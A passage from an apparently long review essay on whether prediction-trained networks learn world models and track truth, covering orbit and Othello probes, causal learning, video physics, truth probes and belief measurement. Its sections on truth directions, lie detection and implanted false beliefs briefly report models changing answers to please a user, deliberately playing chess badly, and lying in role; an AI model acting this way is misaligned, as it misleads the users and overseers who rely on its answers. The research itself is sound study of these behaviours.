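None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. The same search found the right law all five times for the program that was given the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

I would read the table more cautiously, because all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and the searches that produced them differed only in which 1,000 of its answers they used. When no simple formula fits a set of answers, a search will return a different bad formula each time.

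 The five formulas are therefore better evidence that the network had no usable law than that it had five.

The test was also harder for the network than for the program. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit, so almost nothing about it can be inferred from the positions. The program received the masses as input, while the network had to infer their effect from two sample forces that Vafa and colleagues supplied for each test orbit. This doesn't explain the poor results for our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces within each orbit to remove the effect of the planet's mass.

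### Does fine-tuning damage what it tests?

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so it might destroy knowledge the network already had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Observer Effect in World Models* by repeating the planetary experiment. They compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which left the network unchanged, on 50 test sets unlike the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
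|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network's activity | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, while the original training data covered a wide range of masses. Fine-tuning mostly changed the deeper layers. The neurons that changed most carried less information about speed and distance afterwards, but just as much about mass.

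So the network's activity did contain a good deal of information about force, even though its force predictions were poor. But the average error of 25 per cent is much larger than the error in the orbit predictions, and Internò and colleagues didn't test whether the orbit predictions depend on this information. Their result is also compatible with what Vafa and colleagues set out to measure, which is whether the network retains Newton's law after seeing a few planets around similar stars, as a physicist who knew the law would.

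### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on the five-position line and on Othello. All of these networks almost always predicted legal moves. The table compares the transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
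| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line task, training helped the LSTM on both measures but the transformer on only one. In Othello, training made the transformer worse at telling boards apart and no better at recognising the same board reached by different moves.

The trained transformer was worse at telling two different Othello boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (D-IB 0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). Four other types of network showed the same gap, in both Othello and the line. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

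This looks like an interface encoding, with legal moves in place of payoffs. In random games, a network that treated boards with the same legal moves as identical would predict the next move just as well as one that distinguished them.

A network that merged positions with the same legal next moves would soon make mistakes on later moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow every move, but a step left reaches the end of the line only from position 2, and another step left is then illegal. A network that had really merged the three would therefore predict illegal moves, and the trained transformer didn't. In the earlier experiments, editing the Othello board inside a network also changed its moves to fit the edited board. The inductive bias probe therefore seems to show which distinctions a network relies on first when it learns something new, and these are only some of the distinctions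 it tracks.

A network can also have a low D-IB even if it records all 64 squares of an Othello board perfectly. Two boards may differ by a single disc, and the network might reasonably guess that such similar boards have the same label. Prediction training helped a great deal on more natural questions. When fine-tuned to judge whether a board had more black or white discs, the transformer trained on prediction was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.

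### A network that fits ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the planetary failure in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the task. Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens by cutting each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

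It had only partly done so. Liu and colleagues searched the token lists for a direction that matched the true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of about 0.86. In this map, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Such a map makes it hard to work out a force that depends on distance, although the network's accurate predictions imply that it recovered positions more precisely in some other form. In tests on simple waves, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

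Liu and colleagues then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to cope with such errors. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens at every amount of data tested.

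What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see.

| Positions visible | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | About 0.999 |

A short calculation shows why two positions lead to forces. Over a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

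The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a network can compute them by addition. The remaining term depends on the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In these simulations Δt was 0.2, so a planet at a distance of 1, where the acceleration is also 1, is pulled 0.04 units off the straight line at each step. To predict well from only two positions, a network must compute something equivalent to that pull. However, every star in the simulations had the same mass, so the networks couldn't learn how force depends on the star's mass.

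### Is the ellipse model false?

Liu and colleagues call the network with the long window a curve-fitter and the one with the short window a physicist. But the curve-fitter represents the orbits in its data accurately. Each simulated planet orbits a fixed star with nothing else pulling on it, so its path really is an ellipse, and the network's activity gives the size and shape of that ellipse almost exactly.

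The ellipse model is less general than the force model. If an asteroid hit the planet halfway through the sequence, the planet would move onto a new ellipse, and a network that fits one curve to all 100 positions would mix up the two orbits. A network that computes forces from two positions would be right again as soon as both positions came after the impact. Liu and colleagues expect the force model to do better in such unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test it. A model with limited scope can still be true in the situations it covers. Newton's law has limits too, since it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong.

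No orbit in the training data included an impact, so the data could not favour forces over ellipses. Training on prediction favoured ellipses, since the networks with longer windows, which learned ellipses, made more accurate predictions. A curve fitted to many noisy positions is more reliable than a force calculated from two. To get the force model, Liu and colleagues had to withhold information that improves prediction. This is evidence against the idea that lower loss by itself leads to deeper laws, at least when the data come from a single kind of situation.

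### Causes from text

Data that include impacts or other interventions can distinguish between models that fit passive observations equally well. If two quantities rise and fall together, either could cause the other. Setting one by hand and watching whether the other changes shows which is the cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively observed data can learn only associations, not what would happen under an intervention or what would have happened if things had been different.

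Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested this with an artificial language that describes systems of four variables. Each variable is the sum of a constant, random noise and the effects of the variables before it. Ten numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, define a system, so there are 59,049 possible systems. Each has a four-letter name that is unrelated to how the system works.

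The hardest questions in this language are counterfactuals. Suppose the second variable equals the first plus noise, and the first is 2.0 and the second is 2.1. What would the second have been if the first had been −1.0? The noise was 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1 and would have been the same, so the answer is −1.0 + 0.1 = −0.9.

A transformer learned to predict the next token in two kinds of text. One kind reported the results of experiments, such as the values of all four variables in a system after someone had set the third to −1.5. The other gave counterfactual questions with the correct answers worked out. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text included only the experiments.

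On counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems, its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average. It did equally well on systems whose counterfactuals it had seen. It couldn't have memorised the answers for the 1,000, so it must have combined what it learned about each system from the experiments with a general method learned from the other systems.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained linear probes to read the ten numbers from the transformer's activity. In the best layer for each number, the probes' accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. In the example they describe, they changed the activity until the probe's reading of one number went from 0 to 1, and the transformer then gave the correct answers for the altered system.

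The experiment refutes the claim that a prediction task can't lead to causal knowledge, but the result depends on what was in the text. The transformer never intervened on anything, but it was trained on descriptions of interventions, labelled as such, and on solved counterfactuals for tens of thousands of systems. Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that ordinary language also contains reports of interventions, as when Alice drinks from the bottle in Wonderland and shrinks. Such reports are much less orderly than those in the experiment, and they seldom come with a correct account of what would otherwise have happened. The planetary network's data contained neither interventions nor solved counterfactuals.

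### Surprise at impossible videos

Videos show many pushes and collisions but don't label them. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. One part of the network turns video into a compact representation, and another part predicts the representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels.

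The test comes from research on infants, who look longer at seemingly impossible events. Garrido and colleagues showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen was still there afterwards. They measured surprise as the distance between the network's prediction and what the video then showed, and counted a success when the impossible video produced more surprise. Guessing would succeed half the time.

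V-JEPA succeeded on 98 per cent of pairs in the IntPhys collection, and on 66 and 62 per cent in two others. Untrained networks and a network trained to predict pixels scored close to chance. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the length of video that gave each network its highest score on each property. A smaller V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but no better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether one solid object could pass through another. On the more complicated scenes of *IntPhys 2* (2025), most models tested scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect.

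Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, used probes to examine the layers of V-JEPA 2. About a third of the way through the network, the probes began to separate possible from impossible videos with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy, and also to detect which way objects were moving. The two kinds of information hardly overlapped, which the researchers take as evidence against a single physics engine that serves every task. But knowing an object's direction of motion is little help in noticing that a cube has turned into a cone, so even a network with a physics engine might keep the two kinds of information separate.

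Recognising impossible events is also easier than getting the quantities right. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three small, openly available video generators for scenes with particular physical properties, such as a ball thrown under weaker or stronger gravity than the Earth's. They tracked the ball in each video and calculated the gravity from its path.

Two of the generators often produced smooth, natural-looking motion that didn't match the request. One was tested on gravity. Its balls followed proper parabolas, but the strength of gravity depended on the random noise the generator started from and hardly at all on the request. The other made balls bounce with almost no loss of energy, however bouncy they were supposed to be. The scenes were plain computer drawings, and their difference from the videos used in training may have made the task harder. But a parabola is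 the right shape under any gravity, so a generator can learn the shape from ordinary footage without having to learn that gravity can vary.

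## Does predicting human text favour truth or what people write?

Text records what people say happened, unlike a simulated orbit or a video of a rolling ball, which records the motion itself. People make mistakes, repeat rumours, lie and write fiction. A language model's loss depends on how well it predicts what a writer will say, whether or not the writer is right.

### Two shopkeepers

Suppose a model learns from the account books of two shopkeepers, Ruth and Tom. Each kept half of the books, and the covers have no names. Ruth adds correctly, but Tom always forgets to carry, so he writes 75 instead of 85 for 47 + 38. The table compares three models on sums that require carrying.

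| What the model goes by | Probabilities for 85 and 75 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct addition alone | 99% and 1% | 3.33 bits |
| How often people write each answer | 50% and 50% | 1 bit |
| Each shopkeeper's method, and whose book it is | 100% for that shopkeeper's answer | 0 bits |

The model in the top row has the correct answers but does worst, because it predicts as if writers had them too. The model in the middle row predicts from common opinion, which is sometimes enough. On the first line of an unsigned book, nothing shows who is writing, so no model can average less than 1 bit. Further down the page, Tom's earlier answers identify him, so a model that can distinguish the two shopkeepers does better.

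A model could memorise what each shopkeeper writes for every sum in its training data. To predict Ruth's answer to a new sum, though, it has to add correctly, so a text predictor can gain from tracking the facts. It gains just as much from being able to add Tom's way, and nothing in the loss identifies Ruth's method as the correct one.

The truth does have an advantage if Tom guesses, because his errors are scattered. Suppose he picks each answer at random from 100 numbers. On an unsigned first line, the best prediction then gives 50.5 per cent to 85, the correct answer, and 0.5 per cent to each of the other numbers, even though half of the books are worthless.

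### Scattered errors and shared ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference on transformers. The training text contained 5,000 maths problems, each with a correct and a wrong worked solution. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, as Tom's rule does.

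Each model's score was the probability it assigned to the correct solution, divided by the total it assigned to that solution and every error the random or false rule could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. A model with 86 million weights scored 59 per cent when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 49 per cent after Krestnikov adjusted for answer length. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution in either case.

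Simpler measures make the preference look much larger. When Krestnikov compared each correct solution with a single wrong one, the same 86-million-weight model ranked the correct one higher 87 per cent of the time. But each problem had 12 possible random errors on average, so a model could assign only half of its probability to the correct answer and still rank it far above any one error.

When Krestnikov made a false rule longer by adding constants for the model to remember, the preference for the truth didn't grow. The correct share was 56 per cent against a rule with one constant and 51 per cent against a rule with 64. This counts against description length as the explanation, although it seems a natural one because a model needs fewer bits to store one rule than a list of random errors. The 56 per cent figure also shows that a consistent false rule sometimes loses slightly to the truth,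 and nobody has explained why.

Larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion weights, were more easily misled. Their correct share was about 55 per cent when they couldn't learn to predict the error for a given problem, and about 43 per cent when they could. Even then, they gave the correct answer more probability than the error they had learned to predict.

### Learning which texts to trust

Tom's early mistakes help a model predict his later ones. Joshi and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models pick up truthful and untruthful kinds of writer from their training text, a view that *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how much a model gains from doing so. In their simplest case, each text answers two questions. A share ρ of the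 texts give only correct answers, and the rest give answers picked at random from a very long list. On the second answer, a model that knows which kind of text it is reading saves

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits compared with a model that doesn't. This is the entropy of the two kinds of text. A random answer is almost never correct, so the second answer reveals which kind of text it belongs to, and the loss of a model that didn't already know includes that extra surprise. The saving is a full bit if half of the texts are reliable, but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

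Even the smaller improvement in prediction was enough for a network to learn to distinguish true texts from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on texts of which 99 per cent were correct. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones, and the transformer became less confident of a correct second answer after a wrong first one. In their simplified version of this network, the answer in the text and the answer the network has memorised cancel out when they match. This leaves weaker activity for true statements than for false ones, which the network's next step converts into greater confidence after true statements.

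Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on ordinary text, also predicts differently after false statements. When it completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues made the correct answer more probable again by shifting the model's activity in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones. The model's predictions therefore depend on its activity in that direction.

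It is less clear that this something is truth. In the small transformer's training data, the "true" answer to a question was the most frequent one, so the network could have been tracking agreement with the majority. Evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event was labelled "false" if it didn't happen, even when the article correctly reported that, as with a cancelled strike.

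### Maps and dates

Writers seldom disagree about where Paris is or when Dante died, so places and dates are an easier test of whether a model learns about the world from text at all. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works of art through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to recover each one's location or date. With the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures' years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

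Gurnee and Tegmark saw a possible flaw in this evidence. A model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn each country's average latitude and longitude. The probe's output would then look like a world map even if the model had no such map. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes tended to put the missing country's places in roughly the right direction but not the right position. On an error scale where random guessing scores 0.5, leaving a country out raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16.

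Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors to measure how much of the map comes from word associations alone. A static word vector is a list of numbers for a word, based on which other words tend to appear near it, and is the same in every sentence. One set of vectors, GloVe, covers single words, so Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Another set has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places or people with the same name have different vectors.

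| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude and longitude | Typical error in place | R² for year of death | Typical error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

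A good deal of geography can therefore be learned from which words appear together. For example, the vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. Llama's advantage over GloVe came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Even Llama's probe ordered places poorly within a country. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing that continent's average position for every place in it.

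Llama still located places about three times as precisely as the article vectors did, even though the article vectors had the advantage of being tied to the exact place each name meant. Barenholtz accepts that this could reflect either richer word associations or something different in kind. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* also reports individual neurons that track location or date, along with some simple interventions on them. Comparing probes can't determine what those neurons do.

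Learning word associations can also mean learning about the world, because facts about the world cause some of those associations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. They proved that this regularity makes word vectors for the months form a circle, and found the same shape in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months together. They explain this by a hidden variable that affects many words at once, which for months is presumably the time of year. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs of a similar loop for longitude, which also returns to its starting point, although the method didn't yield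 precise coordinates.

None of this separates truth from common opinion. To do that, researchers would need to test places whose locations people often get wrong. Many people assume that Reno, in Nevada, lies east of Los Angeles, but it is slightly further west. The Llama probe has a typical error of 758 kilometres, so it is far too imprecise to show whether the model represents Reno's real position or the one people assume.

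### Do different models converge?

If the world itself shapes what models learn, models with different training should end up with similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that larger models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

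To test this, a researcher might show photographs to one model and their captions to another, then check whether the two models treat the same items as similar. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, while others compare only each item's nearest neighbours.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, which raises many of the whole-pattern scores by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models, compared with 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

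To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's items so that captions no longer belonged to their photographs, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level. This correction removed most of the convergence in the whole-pattern measures. Models still matched well above chance in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows this up by measuring relations and distances separately, among distant items as well as close ones.

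Agreement about neighbours is much weaker than a shared picture of reality. Two models placing whales next to sharks wouldn't show whether either model treats whales as fish. Models trained on the same web pages could also converge on the same mistakes. Agreement between an image model and a text model is better evidence that the similarity comes from the world itself, since photographs don't contain most of the misconceptions that people write down.

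### The search for an internal marker of truth

A model that tracks both the facts and writers' mistakes might mark statements internally as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued that tracking truth could help a model predict text, looked for such a marker in the 33-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA model. They trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on scientific facts, where the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time.

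Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the same probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get a negated statement right only when it got the original wrong, which would be about 18 per cent of the time, so the probes did respond to negation, but not nearly enough. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes got only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated facts right.

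They also tried a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a way to read probabilities from the model's internal activity so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should if they measure truth. They found one, but it only tracked which of the two sentences contained a negation.

Better training data could fix the trouble with "not". A deeper problem is that researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and most people would label those statements the same way. On such data, probes for "true", "commonly believed" and "found in textbooks" would give nearly the same answers. To separate them, researchers need popular misconceptions and little-known truths, but their own labels are least reliable for disputed statements. For example, the data that Levinstein and Herrmann used labels the statement that humans have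 five senses as true. Many people believe this, but it isn't clearly true, so a probe for common belief would score better on it than a probe for truth. Checking that a probe treats a statement and its negation consistently doesn't help either, because if people commonly believe a statement, they commonly disbelieve its negation.

Later work has found more general markers. According to the summary in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that several families of models separate true from false statements along a single direction, which carries over from one subject to another. Whether this holds for negated statements depends partly on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without negation. In layers 4 to 10, these probes almost always labelled true negated statements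 false and false ones true. In the middle layers, the labels were the right way round. The network seems to represent the effect of "not" on a sentence only after several layers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on one kind were also good at ranking true statements above false ones in the others. This included fiction, so a probe trained on facts about the world also treats "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. A person might well call that sentence true, but it isn't true of the world. It is what a well-informed writer would say, and so are the facts in the other categories.

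The probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. They scored about the same when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe that measured only whether statements were true would have ranked those statements backwards and scored close to 0.

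A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one of them, so some general truth direction exists. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activity along this direction, its answers became slightly less accurate. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth worked better, raising the model's confidence in correct answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the general direction may play no part in making answers truthful.

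### When is a model lying?

A lie detector for language models would need to compare what a model asserts with what it believes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples of honest and dishonest answers in 12 settings. Often they asked a model a question neutrally, then asked again under pressure, for instance while it played a public relations officer with something to hide. They treated the second answer as a possible lie if it contradicted the first. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 review the examples with full information, and it changed about a quarter of the labels.

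They trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. On the same chance-based scale as before, scores on familiar kinds of lie rose from 0.60 to 0.95. Scores on kinds of lie left out of the training stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than those of models that had only been given a prompt asking about lies. Whether the training carried over to a new kind of lie depended on surface similarity. For example, training on cases where a model denied that it could draw pictures with text characters helped to detect a model playing chess badly on purpose.

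The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no extra training. But a model can often infer from a transcript that somebody has a reason to lie, so a high score doesn't show that it is using its own beliefs.

Hopkins and colleagues consider several explanations for the failure. One follows from the idea of text as testimony. A model trained to predict many writers can adopt the outlook of any of them, so while it plays a public relations officer, it may represent the company's story as true. Its answer would then contradict what it said earlier without being a lie, and the label would be wrong.

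### Training on false documents

Researchers can also change what the text says and see whether a model follows it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, took Llama 3.3 70B after its training as a chatbot and trained it further on 40,000 invented documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written by a language model as though some false claim were true. They tested 24 claims one at a time, at four levels of plausibility:

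| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| A blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

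Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would merely repeat a false claim or also use it elsewhere. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentioned the claim, but hotter ovens would affect all three answers. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

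In practical tasks, the model consistently relied on the false claims, except for the blatantly false ones. The claims also affected reasoning several steps away. In one case, the false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Claims spread less when the model was trained on rewordings of a single description instead of varied documents. Editing the weights directly often taught the model one consequence of a claim but not the others.

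Most of the implanted claims also survived challenges. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had been false and that it should reason from first principles, but this weakened the claims only slightly. When another model argued against a claim over four rounds of conversation, the trained model often defended it with details from the invented documents.

Blatant errors were more fragile, and probes could tell them apart from real knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model seems to have kept the true law alongside the false one and used whichever suited the context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this kind of training doesn't always implant a belief, and that a model which appears to believe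 a claim may be playing a role.

The spread of the claims counts against the idea that models only repeat sentences, because the training changed information that the model uses in many different tasks. It also shows that the training process itself does little to favour truth, since the loss was calculated in the same way for the invented documents as for any others. The main resistance came from conflict with everything else the model had learned. The inverse cube law contradicts a great deal of physics text, while little other text depends on whether one golfer turned down a contract. Such conflict protects a model only from falsehoods that clash with most other text. Similarly, nothing protected Krestnikov's models from most consistent false rules.

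### Does one hidden belief explain a model's answers?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied models' behaviour rather than their internal activity. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that single number should predict its answers to many different questions. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

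Each kind of problem had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts. The model had to estimate a probability in three of the prompts and make a decision in the other 13. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets, and anyone who wants the best average result should make the same choice throughout a set. The table shows what a model should do if it estimates that a patient has a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease.

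| Screen if the chance is at least | Equivalent bet: points won if the patient has the disease, with 1 lost otherwise | Equivalent harm of a missed case, relative to a needless test | Choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | Screen, or take the bet |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | Screen, or take the bet |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | Don't screen or bet |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | Don't screen or bet |

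Real answers are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder assumed that a stronger belief only makes a "yes" more likely:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

Here z is the hidden degree of belief for the case, and the log-odds of a probability p is log [p / (1 − p)]. Each prompt has its own a and b, and b must be positive. Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

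For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions, which suggests that a single degree of belief captures most of what is predictable.

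A flexible formula might fit many patterns that have little to do with belief, so Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test, predicting answers to a type of prompt, or a kind of problem, that they hadn't used to fit the formula. For the best models, the predictions still accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. When they asked one of these models directly for a probability, that answer alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

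Wording affected weaker models more. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was described differently. People do this too. Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model can still have a degree of belief that affects its answers, even if it doesn't turn that belief into decisions as instructed.

The belief can also change as a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per problem, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the passages. What looks like the model's belief is therefore partly specific to one conversation and partly shared across all its conversations about the case.

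This test measures consistency, so it can't show that a model's beliefs are accurate. A model that overestimated everyone's risk of kidney disease, and acted on those estimates, could score just as well. Most of the models also received further training after learning to predict text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two stages.

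## Are useful representations beliefs?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network trained only to predict text would have no beliefs, even if it had an accurate world model and used it for every prediction. Sceptics such as Bender and Shanahan doubt that a predictor's internal states are about the world. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that they are, but object that the states have the wrong function to be beliefs.

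### The objection from truth

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some representations are defective if they are false, and others aren't. Someone who merely imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake. Someone who falsely believes it does, even if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen.
2. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for belief.
3. The standard for a model's internal states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
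4. A model trained only on text is supposed to give the right probabilities to the next token. A false state that improves these probabilities has nothing wrong with it, and a true state that worsens them is defective.
5. Truth is therefore not the standard for any of the model's states, and none of them is a belief.

This applies even to a world model that happens to be true. Suppose everyone who wrote the training text thought the Sun circled the Earth. A network could represent the real solar system along with the writers' mistake about it, or it could simply represent the Sun as circling the Earth. The second model would be simpler and would predict the text just as well, so training would not require a true one. If the writers had been right, the same training would have produced a true model, but only because a true model helped predict what they wrote.

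### Would people have beliefs on this argument?

The same argument, applied to natural selection, seems to show that people have no beliefs either. Natural selection kept the brain states that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether those states were true or false. Since people do have beliefs, what a process rewards can't by itself determine the standard for judging the states it produces.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) also points out that people track the truth in some domains although evolution maximised genetic fitness. But the paper uses this to argue against the claim that a system trained on prediction can't track truth, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it can. To answer the objection, the comparison has to show that a state can come to have truth as its standard through a process that rewards something else, as human belief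 seems to have done.

Hofweber and colleagues could reply that people have perception, whose function is to show how things are. They suggest that a language model connected to a camera might have beliefs for this reason. But perception presumably got its function from natural selection. If eyes came to have the function of showing where a cliff edge is because animals that saw the edge survived, then a representation's usefulness can make truth the standard it has to meet. It isn't clear why usefulness for prediction couldn't do the same.

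### How a state earned its place

Millikan and Papineau's link between truth and function suggests how this could happen. On Millikan's theory, a heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Selection favored pumping only because it helped animals reproduce, but pumping is still the heart's function. A weak heart that kept a man out of a war, and so allowed him to have more children, would still perform its function badly.

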